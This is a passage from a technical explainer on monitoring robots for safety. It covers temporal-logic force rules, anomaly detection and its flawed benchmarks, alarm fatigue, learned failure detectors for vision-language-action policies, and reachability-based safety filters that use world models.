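Some force limits depend on the time since impact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) applies ISO's limits for a trapped hand, which are 280 N during the first half second after impact and 140 N from then on. A single threshold can't enforce both limits, because 140 N would flag brief bumps that ISO permits and 280 N would allow a robot to keep crushing the hand at 200 N.

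Signal temporal logic is a notation for such rules, which the computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. It combines ordinary comparisons, such as "force is below 50 N", with the words "always" and "eventually" and a time window. The rule "after force exceeds 100 N, it must fall below 50 N within 0.5 seconds" becomes

always ( *f* > 100 → eventually within 0.5 s ( *f* < 50 ) )

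where *f* is the force and the arrow means "if this, then that". A computer can check any recording against the formula and return yes or no.

The robustness score measures how close the robot came to breaking the rule, which is information a monitor usually needs. The score is positive when the recording obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size shows by how much. Each part of the formula contributes a margin, such as 50 − *f* for "*f* < 50". "Eventually" takes the largest margin in the window, because the condition only has to hold once, while "always" takes the smallest, because the condition has to hold at every moment.

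An "if–then" rule holds if the first part is false or the second is true, so its score is the larger of those two margins. At time *t*, the score is

ρ(*t*) = the larger of 100 − *f*(*t*) and 50 − (the lowest force in the next 0.5 s)

The value for the whole recording is its smallest ρ(*t*). Suppose the force peaks at 120 N and falls no lower than 60 N in the next half second. The first margin is 100 − 120 = −20 and the second is 50 − 60 = −10. The larger is −10, so the recording violates the rule by 10 N.

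| Peak force | Lowest force in the next 0.5 s | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 120 N | 60 N | −10 N |
| 120 N | 45 N | +5 N |
| 103 N | 60 N | −3 N |
| 5,000 N | 45 N | +5 N |

The 103 N peak breaks the rule by only 3 N, because a peak 3 N lower would not have triggered the rule. A 5,000 N blow passes with the same score as a moderate push, because the rule has no upper limit on force. To catch such a blow, an engineer would have to add a second clause, such as "force is always below 280 N", and take the smaller of the two scores.

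The monitor also can't give a final verdict when the force peaks, because it has to wait up to half a second to detect whether the force drops. By then, a person may be hurt. To prevent the violation, it has to use predicted readings, as the test pilots' warning system does.

### Harms that formulas cannot express

A formula can only refer to quantities that a sensor measures. If a robot has an ordinary camera and no thermometer, no formula over its readings can limit the temperature of a pan of wax. The camera does record a bag of sweets spilling, but nobody has a formula that identifies the spill from the images.

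Engineers can get around this by letting a neural network supply one of the quantities. The rule might be "the spill score must always stay below 0.5", with a classifier computing the score from the camera image. The rule is still checked exactly, but if the classifier gives a tipping cup a score of 0.2, the cup passes as safe. The hard part of defining a spill is now left to the classifier and its training examples.

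Formulas also miss differences in meaning between identical measurements. A robot may apply 60 N to someone's back to help them out of a chair or to push them away from a door. The readings could match throughout, and the only difference is whether the person wants to be moved. A robot that stays switched off satisfies every limit on force, as Zanella and colleagues point out, even if a patient is waiting for it to bring medicine.

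### Deviation from normal

Engineers write formulas only for dangers they have thought of. Anomaly detection covers the rest by learning what normal operation looks like and scoring how far new readings differ from it.

One common anomaly score is the distance from a new reading to the nearest readings in a record of normal operation. Another is reconstruction error, the difference between a reading and a network's rebuilt version of it. The network learns to compress normal readings into a few numbers and rebuild them, so it has to rely on regularities in the data. When a reading doesn't follow those regularities, the network rebuilds it less accurately and the error is larger.

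Suppose a machine has two sensors, and in normal operation the second always reads twice the first. The record contains many pairs of readings, all on the line between (5, 10) and (20, 40). A simple linear model can compress each pair into one number, its position along that line, and rebuild the pair perfectly from that number.

| New reading | Distance from normal data | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
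| (20, 10) | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| (50, 100) | 67.1 | 0 |

Both scores detect the first reading because it breaks the usual relationship. But the second reading is two and a half times higher than anything in the record, and the model still rebuilds it perfectly because it lies on the line. A dangerously overloaded motor could therefore look normal to this detector. Developers need to choose a score that suits the faults they expect, although the method was appealing because it didn't require them to specify any faults. Researchers use similar scores on robots' planned actions and internal activations.

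Both scores measure how unusual a reading is, not how dangerous it is. A robot that carries a new type of box produces unusual readings even though nothing is wrong. If a robot has passed a knife over its operator's hand every day for a year, that movement scores as normal. A detector that keeps updating its record of normal operation can also miss slow wear, because each day's vibration is only slightly worse than the day before. The method works to the extent that the machine was safe during recording and most departures from the recorded behaviour are faults.

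### How scoring rules flattered the detectors

For years, anomaly detectors looked close to perfect in published results, largely because of a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags even one reading during a fault, the rule gives it credit for flagging every reading in the fault.

If a recording has 10,000 readings and one fault that lasts for 100 of them, a program that flags 3% of readings at random has a 95% chance of hitting the fault at least once. It typically flags three faulty readings and 297 normal ones, so its F1 is about 0.015. Point adjustment then counts all 100 faulty readings as detected, which raises F1 to 0.40 even though the flags are random. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced an earlier finding that random scores can reach an adjusted F1 of 0.891.

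Six widely used test datasets also have flaws, including wrong labels, trivially easy anomalies and unrealistic numbers of anomalies, according to *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026). *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, adds that some readings labelled as anomalies cannot be told apart from normal ones.

Liu and Paparrizos built a benchmark called TSB-AD in 2024 to correct such errors. It has 1,070 recordings, and they used it to compare 40 detectors. Their main score is a version of PR-AUC that tolerates small errors in timing. None of the 40 reached an average score of 0.5 out of 1, and simple statistical methods often did better than neural networks.

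Lyu tested whether random scores can still rate well under the newer scoring rules, using 250 recordings with one anomaly each. For every recording, Lyu took the best result from six real detectors and checked how often random scores reached at least 90% of it. The table also shows the results when a researcher makes several random attempts and reports only the best.

| Scoring rule | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
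|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near the anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PR-AUC | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Random scores seldom pass for a real detector under any of these rules if they get only one attempt. But researchers often run a neural network from several random starting points, and if they report only the best run, luck can look like skill under affiliation F1 and AUROC. Lyu's random detectors had no skill, and picking the best run of a slightly skilled detector would inflate its results at least as much.

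Each recording contains a single anomaly, which a random detector may happen to rank highly. Its AUROC therefore varies widely around 0.5, and the best of many attempts can look excellent. Its PR-AUC stays close to the share of anomalous readings, which was only 0.34% in the median recording. The AUROC of any monitor tested on only a few unsafe events may be misleading for the same reason.

### When people stop responding to alarms

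At 20 readings a second, the rate in the test pilots' warning system, a monitor makes 1.7 million checks a day. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce more than 1,700 false alarms a day, although many would come in bursts.

Hospitals have long had this problem, which they call alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for their 2014 study *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients in 31 days. The team reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

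Defining danger precisely doesn't prevent false alarms. Many bedside alarms use a simple physical limit, such as a maximum heart rate, but a loose electrode can produce a reading over the limit, and a patient who sits up may exceed it for a few harmless seconds.

There is some direct evidence that too many alarms slow people down. In a 2015 study, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Busy shifts could explain part of this, since they may bring both more alarms and slower responses.

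Industrial control rooms have the same problem during emergencies, because one fault can set off hundreds of limit alarms at once. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

Designers can reduce brief false alarms by triggering an alarm only after a reading has stayed over its limit for several seconds. That delay is often acceptable for heart rate, but a robot can crush a hand in less time. For fast dangers, the monitor must act automatically, so false alarms will keep stopping the robot.

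### Sensor models that produce words

An alarm would be easier for a nurse or an engineer to judge if it came with a description of what happened. "Heart rate doubled while the patient was lying still" suggests what to check better than "unusual reading on channel 4" does. Several recent models are designed to connect sensor data with language in this way.

The largest early example is *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), a family of models trained on 59.7 million hours of data from wearable devices worn by more than 103,000 people. The recordings had no written descriptions, so the researchers generated captions automatically at three levels. Statistical captions give figures such as averages, structural captions describe features such as trends and spikes, and semantic captions name what the person was doing, such as sleeping or running.

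Part of the training resembles CLIP's, with sensor recordings in place of images. To classify a new recording, a user writes several possible descriptions and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the recording's, without training a classifier. The survey *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (2026) contrasts this with feeding the sensor embeddings into a language model, which can then answer questions about them.

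Zhang and colleagues report that SensorLM recognised activities better than earlier models when it had written descriptions of them instead of labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining* (2026), which introduces a rival model, reports much worse results for SensorLM. The table gives SensorLM's F1 in percent, first with a small classifier trained on labelled examples and then with written descriptions only.

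| Test data | Trained classifier | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| WISDM (everyday movements) | 76.2 | 4.3 |
| UCI-HAR (everyday movements) | 84.0 | 12.9 |
| Diabetes | 52.1 | 46.2 |
| Average of 11 datasets | 60.6 | 20.2 |

A rival model's developers ran this test, and some of the data may differ from the recordings SensorLM was built for. Still, the gap between the columns shows that, on everyday movements, the embeddings contained enough information for a trained classifier to do well, but the written descriptions failed to retrieve it. A safety monitor would therefore probably work much better with labelled examples of the danger than with only its name typed in.

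The captions also limit which dangers the model can learn to name. Software generated them from the sensor data and activity records, so they describe averages, spikes and exercise, but not harm. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) points out that this line of research has not settled whether people's own words could add something the sensors missed. It tests students' short replies about how they feel, which have a median length of three words.

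A sensor-language model could describe sensor readings in a sentence, such as one stating that someone's heart rate rose from 70 to 140 in ten minutes while they sat still. A text monitor could then apply a written rule to that sentence, which it could not do with the raw numbers. But heart rate and step count may be the same whether the person is having a panic attack, running a fever or watching the end of a close football match.

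## Detecting robot failures from a policy's actions and internal activations

A monitor can check more data from a robot than from a wearable device. A network called a policy, often a vision-language-action model (VLA), controls the robot's movements, so a monitor can check the planned movements and the policy's internal activations as well as the sensor readings. Most of these monitors learn to distinguish runs where the robot completes its task from runs where it fails, because task failure is much easier to label than harm.

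### Why a single command reveals little

A robot arm may receive 20 commands a second, each a set of numbers specifying a small movement and a gripper setting. The same command, such as "move one centimetre to the left", can be harmless above an empty table but dangerous if the gripper holds a knife and someone's hand is a centimetre away.

Errors also build up over many commands. A robot may pick up a carrot properly and go wrong only when it tries to put the carrot in a bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that failures in simulated tests began on average 40% of the way through a failed run for one policy and 48% for another. Many of the commands in a typical failed run are therefore normal.

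Many policies output several commands in a sequence called an action chunk. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, and the policy then produces a new one from fresh images. A monitor can use the images, the chunk, or the policy's internal activations. The main detectors differ in which of these they use and whether they need recordings of failures.

| Detector | Needs failed runs | Input | What raises the score |
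|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | Images or activations | The situation is unlike those in successful runs |
| Sentinel | No | Action chunks and video | Successive chunks disagree, or a vision-language model reports no progress |
| Progress probes | No | Activations | The robot falls behind schedule |
| SAFE | Yes | Activations | The activations resemble those in failed runs |
| Hide-and-Seek | Yes | Recent sequence of activations | The sequence resembles the telltale moments of failed runs |
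| ReAP | Yes | Images and the planned chunk | The current or predicted scene resembles those in failed runs |

### Unfamiliar scenes and conflicting plans

FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies anomaly detection to robot policies. Its best-known version trains a network to map embeddings from successful runs to standard random noise. The network maps familiar embeddings close to the centre of the noise and unfamiliar ones far from it, so the distance from the centre serves as the anomaly score. Conformal calibration on successful runs then sets a threshold for each time step.

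*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which compares each action chunk with the previous one. Suppose a policy outputs chunks of eight commands, and the robot executes four before the policy outputs the next chunk. The last four commands of the old chunk and the first four of the new one cover the same moments. If the old chunk steers the robot to the left of a vase and the new one steers it to the right, the robot may hit the vase.

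Two chunks can also differ because the policy chooses at random between two good routes. Sentinel therefore samples many chunks each time and measures the statistical distance *D* between the two sets of plans. The score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run:

score = *D*(plans 1, plans 2) + *D*(plans 2, plans 3) + …

The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of the final scores in successful runs. Agia used 50 such runs for each simulated task and ten for a real-world task.

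A robot that stalls or puts an object in the wrong place can still have consistent plans. Sentinel covers these cases by sending a vision-language model a video of the run so far, along with a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o, the model used for most of the tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. When it received a single picture instead of a video, it flagged every run in a simulated box-closing task, including the successful ones.

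On a real mobile robot that had to push a chair under a table, the comparison of plans caught eight of ten failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten, after 9.6 seconds on average, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures are too few for a precise estimate.

Combining the two checks also adds together their false alarms. For erratic failures in the box-closing task, accuracy fell from 96% when the plan comparison was used alone to 91% when both checks were used. The combination was worthwhile for failures in which the robot acted consistently but made no progress, because recall rose from 44% to 93% while the false alarm rate rose by seven percentage points.

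Agia's tests used policies trained for one task each, and the comparison of plans has done much worse on VLAs. In simulated tests in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), its balanced accuracy was between 51% and 58%, when guessing would score 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm. Sampling many chunks is also slow, with each check taking 224 milliseconds, compared with 67 for running the policy once.

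### Checking whether the robot is on schedule

Progress probes, published in October 2026, use the policy's activations to estimate how much of the task remains. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, trained them on successful runs of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. No person has to label the activations. In a successful run of *T* steps, the correct answer at step *t* is

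share remaining = 1 − *t*/*T*

A linear probe learns to predict this number. During a new run, the monitor compares the probe's reading with the share that would normally remain at that step, given the average length μ of successful runs:

score = reading − (1 − *t*/μ)

A positive score means the robot is behind schedule, and the alarm fires when the score exceeds a threshold set from held-out successful runs.

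The next table shows an invented run in which a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. Successful runs take 100 steps on average, and the threshold is 0.20. At step 45, the robot's gripper closes beside the cup.

| Step | What the robot is doing | Expected share remaining | Probe's reading | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Reaching for the cup | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.01 | No |
| 40 | Lowering the gripper | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | No |
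| 50 | Lifting an empty gripper | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | No |
| 60 | Moving towards the shelf | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.19 | No |
| 62 | Moving towards the shelf | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.21 | Yes |

The probe's reading barely changes after the missed grasp, but the expected share keeps falling, so the gap between them grows until the alarm fires. At 20 steps a second, the delay is 0.85 seconds.

A slow success can trigger the same alarm. If a run needs 150 steps and the probe measures its progress perfectly, the score at step *t* is *t*/100 − *t*/150, which passes 0.20 just after step 60. The monitor also works partly as a timer, because by step 121 the expected share of the task remaining is −0.21, so even a reading of zero, which means the task is done, sets off the alarm. Sentinel's sum is similar in that it can only grow as a run gets longer.

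Failed runs often continue until a time limit, so a plain timer might separate them from successful runs quite well by the end. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't compare the probe with a timer. But a timer would raise its alarms late, and the probe often detected failures earlier.

### What recordings of failures add

SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on the policy's activations from both successful and failed runs. One version, SAFE-MLP, scores each step and adds up the scores. Another, SAFE-LSTM, has a memory of earlier steps. Each training label covers a whole run, so every step of a failed run counts as a failure, including the steps before anything went wrong.

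Bhardwaj and colleagues tested these detectors on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures, across six tasks. The AUROC columns use the highest score in each run. For the new-task results, the team trained each detector on three tasks and tested it on the other three. The last two columns use each method's own calibrated threshold. They show the share of failures caught at a 5% false alarm rate and how far into the run the alarm fired on average.

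| Detector | AUROC | AUROC on new tasks | Failures caught | Average alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, on activations | 0.904 | 0.634 | not reported | not reported |
| Sentinel's comparison of plans | 0.477 | 0.482 | not reported | not reported |
| Progress probe | 0.909 | 0.900 | 64% | 60% of the way |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 0.896 | 77% | 75% of the way |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 0.859 | 72% | 53% of the way |

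FAIL-Detect did much worse on new tasks because it flags anything unfamiliar. The progress probe did nearly as well as SAFE without using any failed runs, and each reading took 0.026 milliseconds. But halfway through the runs, it had caught 19% of the failures.

The results on a real robot arm are less clear. The team tested 120 runs, 20 for each of six tasks, and scored each moment instead of each run. The paper reports an average AUROC of 0.78 for the progress probe, higher than every other method, and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. But averaging the paper's scores for the six tasks gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect, so FAIL-Detect did better by this calculation.

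The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans without spilling them, where its AUROC was 0.26, far worse than guessing. Yet a probe trained without that task scored 0.84 on it. A probe should not do so much better on a task it has never seen, so the figures for this task are unreliable.

### Finding the moment when a run went wrong

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* keeps SAFE's simple labels, one for each run, but no longer treats every step of a failed run as a failure. Its detector reads a sequence of activations and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. Training pairs a failed run with a successful one and compares only their highest scores:

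loss = the larger of 0 and (margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run)

With a margin of 1, a failed run whose score peaks at 0.7 and a successful run whose score peaks at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. Training can lower the loss by raising the failed run's peak, which can occur anywhere in the run. A second loss treats the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

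The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, first on tasks from the training set and then on new ones. OpenVLA and π0 are VLAs, and the real robot was an arm with six joints running π0.5.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE-MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated household tasks | 82.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 83.4 |
| π0, simulated household tasks | 87.0 / 80.1 | 88.5 / 89.2 |
| π0.5, other simulated tasks | 78.8 / 64.1 | 85.6 / 71.3 |
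| Real arm, cubes | 99.2 / 79.7 | 96.6 / 91.4 |
| Real arm, kitchen items | 78.4 / 87.8 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

The new detector does better mostly on new tasks, which matters because nobody can record failures of every job a household robot might be given. However, each test of a new task on the real arm used only 40 runs.

These results are averages over thresholds that allow false alarms on 15%, 20% or 25% of successful runs. Even at 15%, a robot that completes 50 tasks a day would stop needlessly seven or eight times. A stricter threshold would reduce these interruptions but delay alarms for real failures.

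To measure warning time, the team had GPT-5.2 mark when the failure began in each failed run. Human raters accepted 90.7% of its answers. Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before that moment by 2% to 8% of the run's length on average, while SAFE-MLP's came 27% too late in its worst case. But an average can combine early and late alarms, and an early alarm in a run that later fails counts as correct even if it was a lucky guess.

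### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

The detectors described so far assess what has already happened or what the policy is doing now. ReAP also predicts where a planned chunk of actions will lead. Liu and colleagues first train a detector on camera images from successful and failed runs. For a failed run, the target score rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure.

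A second network uses the planned actions and the detector's embedding of the current scene to predict the embedding that the detector would produce after the robot carries out those actions. The detector scores the predicted embedding as if it came from a real scene. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current score or the predicted score reaches its threshold.

The prediction depends on the planned actions. In tests with OpenVLA, the predictor's balanced accuracy was 76.4%. Swapping in actions from another run of the same task lowered it to 66.5%, and retraining the predictor with the actions blanked out lowered it to 60.3%.

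The full ReAP system had an average balanced accuracy of 80.0% across four combinations of policy and simulated tasks. Its alarms came 40.5% of the way through failed runs on average, counting missed failures as 100%. These figures and the paper's time-weighted score imply that ReAP caught about 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful runs. In two of the four settings, the false alarm rate was between 27% and 30%. The current and predicted scores have separate thresholds, so their false alarms add up, as Sentinel's do.

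Warning time is misleading without the false alarm rate. One rival method in the same tests raised alarms 16% of the way through failed runs with π0, much earlier than ReAP. By the same calculation, it also flagged about 93% of successful runs.

On a real robot, ReAP reached a balanced accuracy of 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. Checking a planned chunk of actions added about 14 milliseconds to the policy's own 67 milliseconds. The team recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the tests don't show whether a stop would have come in time to help.

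The best detector is hard to identify because results for the same method vary between papers. Two papers tested SAFE-MLP with OpenVLA on the same ten simulated tasks, but with different runs and thresholds. Hide-and-Seek reported a balanced accuracy of 82.3% on familiar tasks and 77.5% on new ones, while Liu and colleagues reported 68.7%. This gap is larger than the lead that either paper's own detector had over SAFE-MLP on those tasks.

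### Naming the features behind an alarm

An operator can't tell from a high score what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, November 2026) addresses this with a method called MIND. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For OpenVLA, the dictionary has 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time.

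The team listed possible feature names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name if the name is accurate at least 90% of the time when the feature is strongly active, and if it passes the same test on new runs. MIND then tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. The alarm score is a weighted sum of these measurements, so the monitor can list the features that contributed most.

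When a robot closes its gripper before reaching a bowl, a camera shows the missed grasp but not its cause. If the feature for closing the gripper was active but the feature for being near the bowl was not, MIND reports that the gripper closed too early. If both were active, the policy's estimate of the bowl's position may have been wrong.

At least for movement, the features affect the actions they are named after. Forcing a feature to stay active in OpenVLA moved the arm in the named direction in at least 92% of steps for 12 of 14 features, up from 25% or less. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction.

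The explanations are less reliable. A language model turned the list of features into a short diagnosis, and the diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule applied to the same record was right in 16.

In simulation, MIND detected π0.5's failures with an AUROC of 0.991. It caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. The median alarm came ten steps after the failure began. A similar monitor that used the full activations without naming any features had an AUROC of 0.988, so naming the features did not reduce accuracy.

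Ahmed and colleagues also counted the alarms that came before the failure began. With OpenVLA, these made up 7% to 21% of alarms from a combined version of MIND, compared with 29% to 38% for the monitor without names on two of the three groups of tasks. The team considers a lower share better, because an alarm that precedes the failure may be responding to an unrelated difference between runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* treats early alarms as a strength because they leave time to intervene. To settle this, researchers would have to restart runs from the moment of an early alarm and check whether they fail more often than other runs at the same stage.

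On a real robot arm, MIND's AUROC fell to 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove, and to 0.60 for stacking cups. Both uncertainty ranges include 0.5, so the monitor may have been no better than guessing. The best of several variants reached 0.84 and 0.70, but the team picked them using results from the same runs, which probably inflated their scores, as it did for Lyu's random detectors.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the problem to the recordings, because an operator stopped each failing run about two seconds after it went wrong. As a result, only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed runs showed the failure, compared with about 65% for OpenVLA in simulation. Training on equally few simulated runs still gave a median AUROC of at least 0.86, which suggests that the small number of real runs was not the main problem. But a useful monitor has to raise the alarm within those two seconds,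 so the short recordings are also a more realistic test.

### A robot can complete its task and still cause harm

All these detectors are trained to predict whether the robot will complete its task. If a robot carries a knife over someone's hand and puts it in the drawer, the run counts as a success, and a progress probe would give it a failure score near zero because the robot was on schedule. Dropping a sponge would count as a failure even though nobody was at risk.

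In simulation, robot policies often complete a task but behave unsafely along the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recorded runs against rules written in signal temporal logic, such as limits on contact force and on disturbing nearby objects. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke a safety rule. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke one.

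*SafeStage* (2026) found that in 23.9% of all its runs, the robot completed the task but violated the safety requirement. A perfect detector of task failure would raise no alarm in those runs. Often the object reached the right place but ended up in an unsafe or unstable position, which a camera could show even though the run was labeled a "success".

Sometimes the task itself is dangerous. *HazardArena* (2026) trained π0 only on safe tasks, then tested it on a real robot arm with hazardous versions of them. On average, it completed 39.6% of the hazardous tasks, almost as many as the safe ones (46.0%). On tasks that involved handing something to a baby, it completed 89% of the safe versions and 82% of the hazardous ones.

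In a longer task, which involved mixing cleaning products, a failed grasp sometimes kept the robot from finishing. A failure detector would flag a dropped bottle but not the mixing of the chemicals. Training the policy to refuse cut the completion of hazardous tasks to 0.4% and left performance on safe tasks about the same.

The tests of failure detectors described above all score alarms against task outcomes, so they don't show how often an alarm comes before an injury or damage. The closest evidence comes from tasks in which damage counts as failure. Three of Bhardwaj and colleagues' real tasks require the robot to move or pour something without spilling it, including the task with the open bag of sweets, which is hard to write a rule for.

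| Task | Progress probe, AUROC | FAIL-Detect on activations, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Move an open bag of sweets | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Move an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Pour coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Each figure comes from only 20 runs, and some of the failures may not have involved a spill. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the probe performs poorly with coffee beans because a spill takes up little of the image and can happen by chance during normal movements, so the policy's activations may hardly change.

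### Using simulated damage as the label

A better test needs a record of damage that doesn't depend on the task. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, add one to two existing robot simulators. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with 100 points of health and loses some when a force, a temperature or contact with liquid exceeds its limit. For forces, the loss at each step is

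damage = Λ × the larger of 0 and (load − limit)

load = α × impact force + β × squeezing force

Impact force is the part of the contact force along the object's acceleration, and squeezing force is the rest. The constants α and β set how sensitive the object is to each, and Λ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond the limit.

Suppose a paper cup has α = 0.5, β = 1, a limit of 10 and Λ = 0.5. A knock of 14 newtons gives a load of 7 and does no damage. A squeeze of 14 newtons gives a load of 14, so the cup loses two points per step and is completely crushed after 50 steps. The robot might still put the cup in the right place, and an ordinary simulator would then record a success.

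OopsieVerse includes 32 household tasks that a robot can complete either safely or by a damaging shortcut. Researchers could run a failure detector on these tasks and check how many alarms come before the robot damages an object. They could also train SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and ReAP to detect damage instead of task failure, since these detectors need only one label for each run.

Detectors that train only on successful runs are harder to adapt, because someone first has to find and remove the runs that include damage. OopsieVerse can help here too, because people controlling simulated robots by hand recorded safer demonstrations on several tasks when they received live feedback about damage. Even with carefully chosen runs, a progress probe would still measure only progress.

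Developers have to choose the limits and sensitivities for each object, and Balaji and colleagues describe the result as an approximation of real damage. Health points for cups and laptops also don't measure injuries to people, so a detector trained on them might detect damage to a cup but miss an injury to a nearby hand.

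## Predicting and preventing hard-to-describe failures with a world model

A label that marks damage applies only once the damage appears, which can be too late to prevent it. If a robot holding an open bag of sweets jerks the closed end upwards, the sweets slide towards the opening and will fall out even if the robot stops at once. A camera image taken before they fall shows no spill, so a classifier trained to recognise spills would label it safe, as it was trained to do.

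To prevent the spill, a monitor has to detect the last moment when some action could still keep the sweets in the bag. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, can calculate that moment. Engineers used it mainly to avoid collisions, because it required a formula for failure and a model of how everything moves. Researchers have recently replaced both with neural networks, which extends the method to failures that people can recognise only in pictures.

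### Finding the point of no return

The analysis starts from the failure set, which here contains only the states where the failure has already happened. A number ℓ(*s*), called the margin, is negative for states in the failure set and positive for all others. For collisions, the margin could be the distance to the obstacle minus the smallest distance allowed. The analysis then calculates a second number, the safety value:

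V(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max over actions of V(next state) }

V(*s*) is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach from state *s* if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The "max" takes the best result over all possible actions, because the robot needs only one safe option. The "min" takes the lower of that result and the present margin, because a robot that has already spilled the sweets can't undo the failure by acting safely afterwards. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

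A simplified bag of sweets has four states, and the robot can either pull the bag up or lower it.

| State | Margin ℓ | After pulling | After lowering | Safety value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting on the table | 3 | Tilted | Resting | 3 |
| Tilted | 2 | Sweets sliding | Resting | 2 |
| Sweets sliding | 1 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | Spilled | Spilled | −1 |

To find V by hand, start by setting it equal to ℓ in every state, then apply the equation from the bottom row upwards:

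- Spilled: min{−1, max(−1, −1)} = −1
- Sweets sliding: min{1, max(−1, −1)} = −1
- Tilted: min{2, max(−1, 3)} = 2
- Resting: min{3, max(2, 3)} = 3

A second pass changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. The margin and the safety value V differ only while the sweets are sliding, when the margin is still positive because nothing has fallen out, but V is negative because both actions end in a spill. When the bag is tilted, the robot can still avoid a spill. Pulling leads to a state with a V of −1 and lowering leads to one with a V of 3, so a monitor that checks the next state would block the pull and allow the robot to lower the bag.

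Computers can fill in such a table for a system with a few variables by dividing each variable into steps. With ten steps per variable, six variables need a million cells and twelve need a trillion. A table covering the bag, the arm and every sweet would be too large to fill in, and nobody has a reliable formula for how the sweets move.

### A latent safety filter, step by step

Nakamura and colleagues replaced the table with a world model, a network that predicts how a robot's situation will change after an action. Its encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position into a vector called the latent state. Its transition network takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state.

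For the sweets task, the team trained the world model on 1,300 recordings from a real robot arm. The arm moved at random in 1,000, lifted the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled the sweets in the other 150. The recordings had to include spills because a world model can't reliably predict an outcome that is missing from its training data.

People then labelled each image by whether sweets had visibly spilled, and a small classifier learned to calculate the margin ℓ from the latent state. During training, the penalty is the larger of 0 and δ − ℓ for a safe image, and the larger of 0 and δ + ℓ for a failure. The constant δ is positive, so training pushes ℓ above δ for safe images and below −δ for failures. Nobody has to mark when a spill became unavoidable, because V supplies that information.

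The team learned V through reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each practice run starts from the latent state of a recorded image, and the world model predicts the results of a series of actions. One network learns to estimate V from these imagined futures, and another learns to choose the action with the highest V. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the team limited each imagined future to 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recorded data.

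The version of the equation used in training has an extra constant, γ, slightly below 1:

V(*s*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*s*) + γ min{ ℓ(*s*), max over actions of V(next state) }

The constant ensures that the equation has a single solution, but it also makes distant failures look less serious. If the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure, when it drops to −1, then V is 1 − 2γⁿ at *n* steps before the failure. With a γ of 0.9, V would be 0.04 seven steps before the failure and −0.06 six steps before, so a filter that acted only on negative values would not act until six steps before the spill. With a γ of 0.9999, the final value in AnySafe's training, this problem arises only for failures about 7,000 or more steps away.

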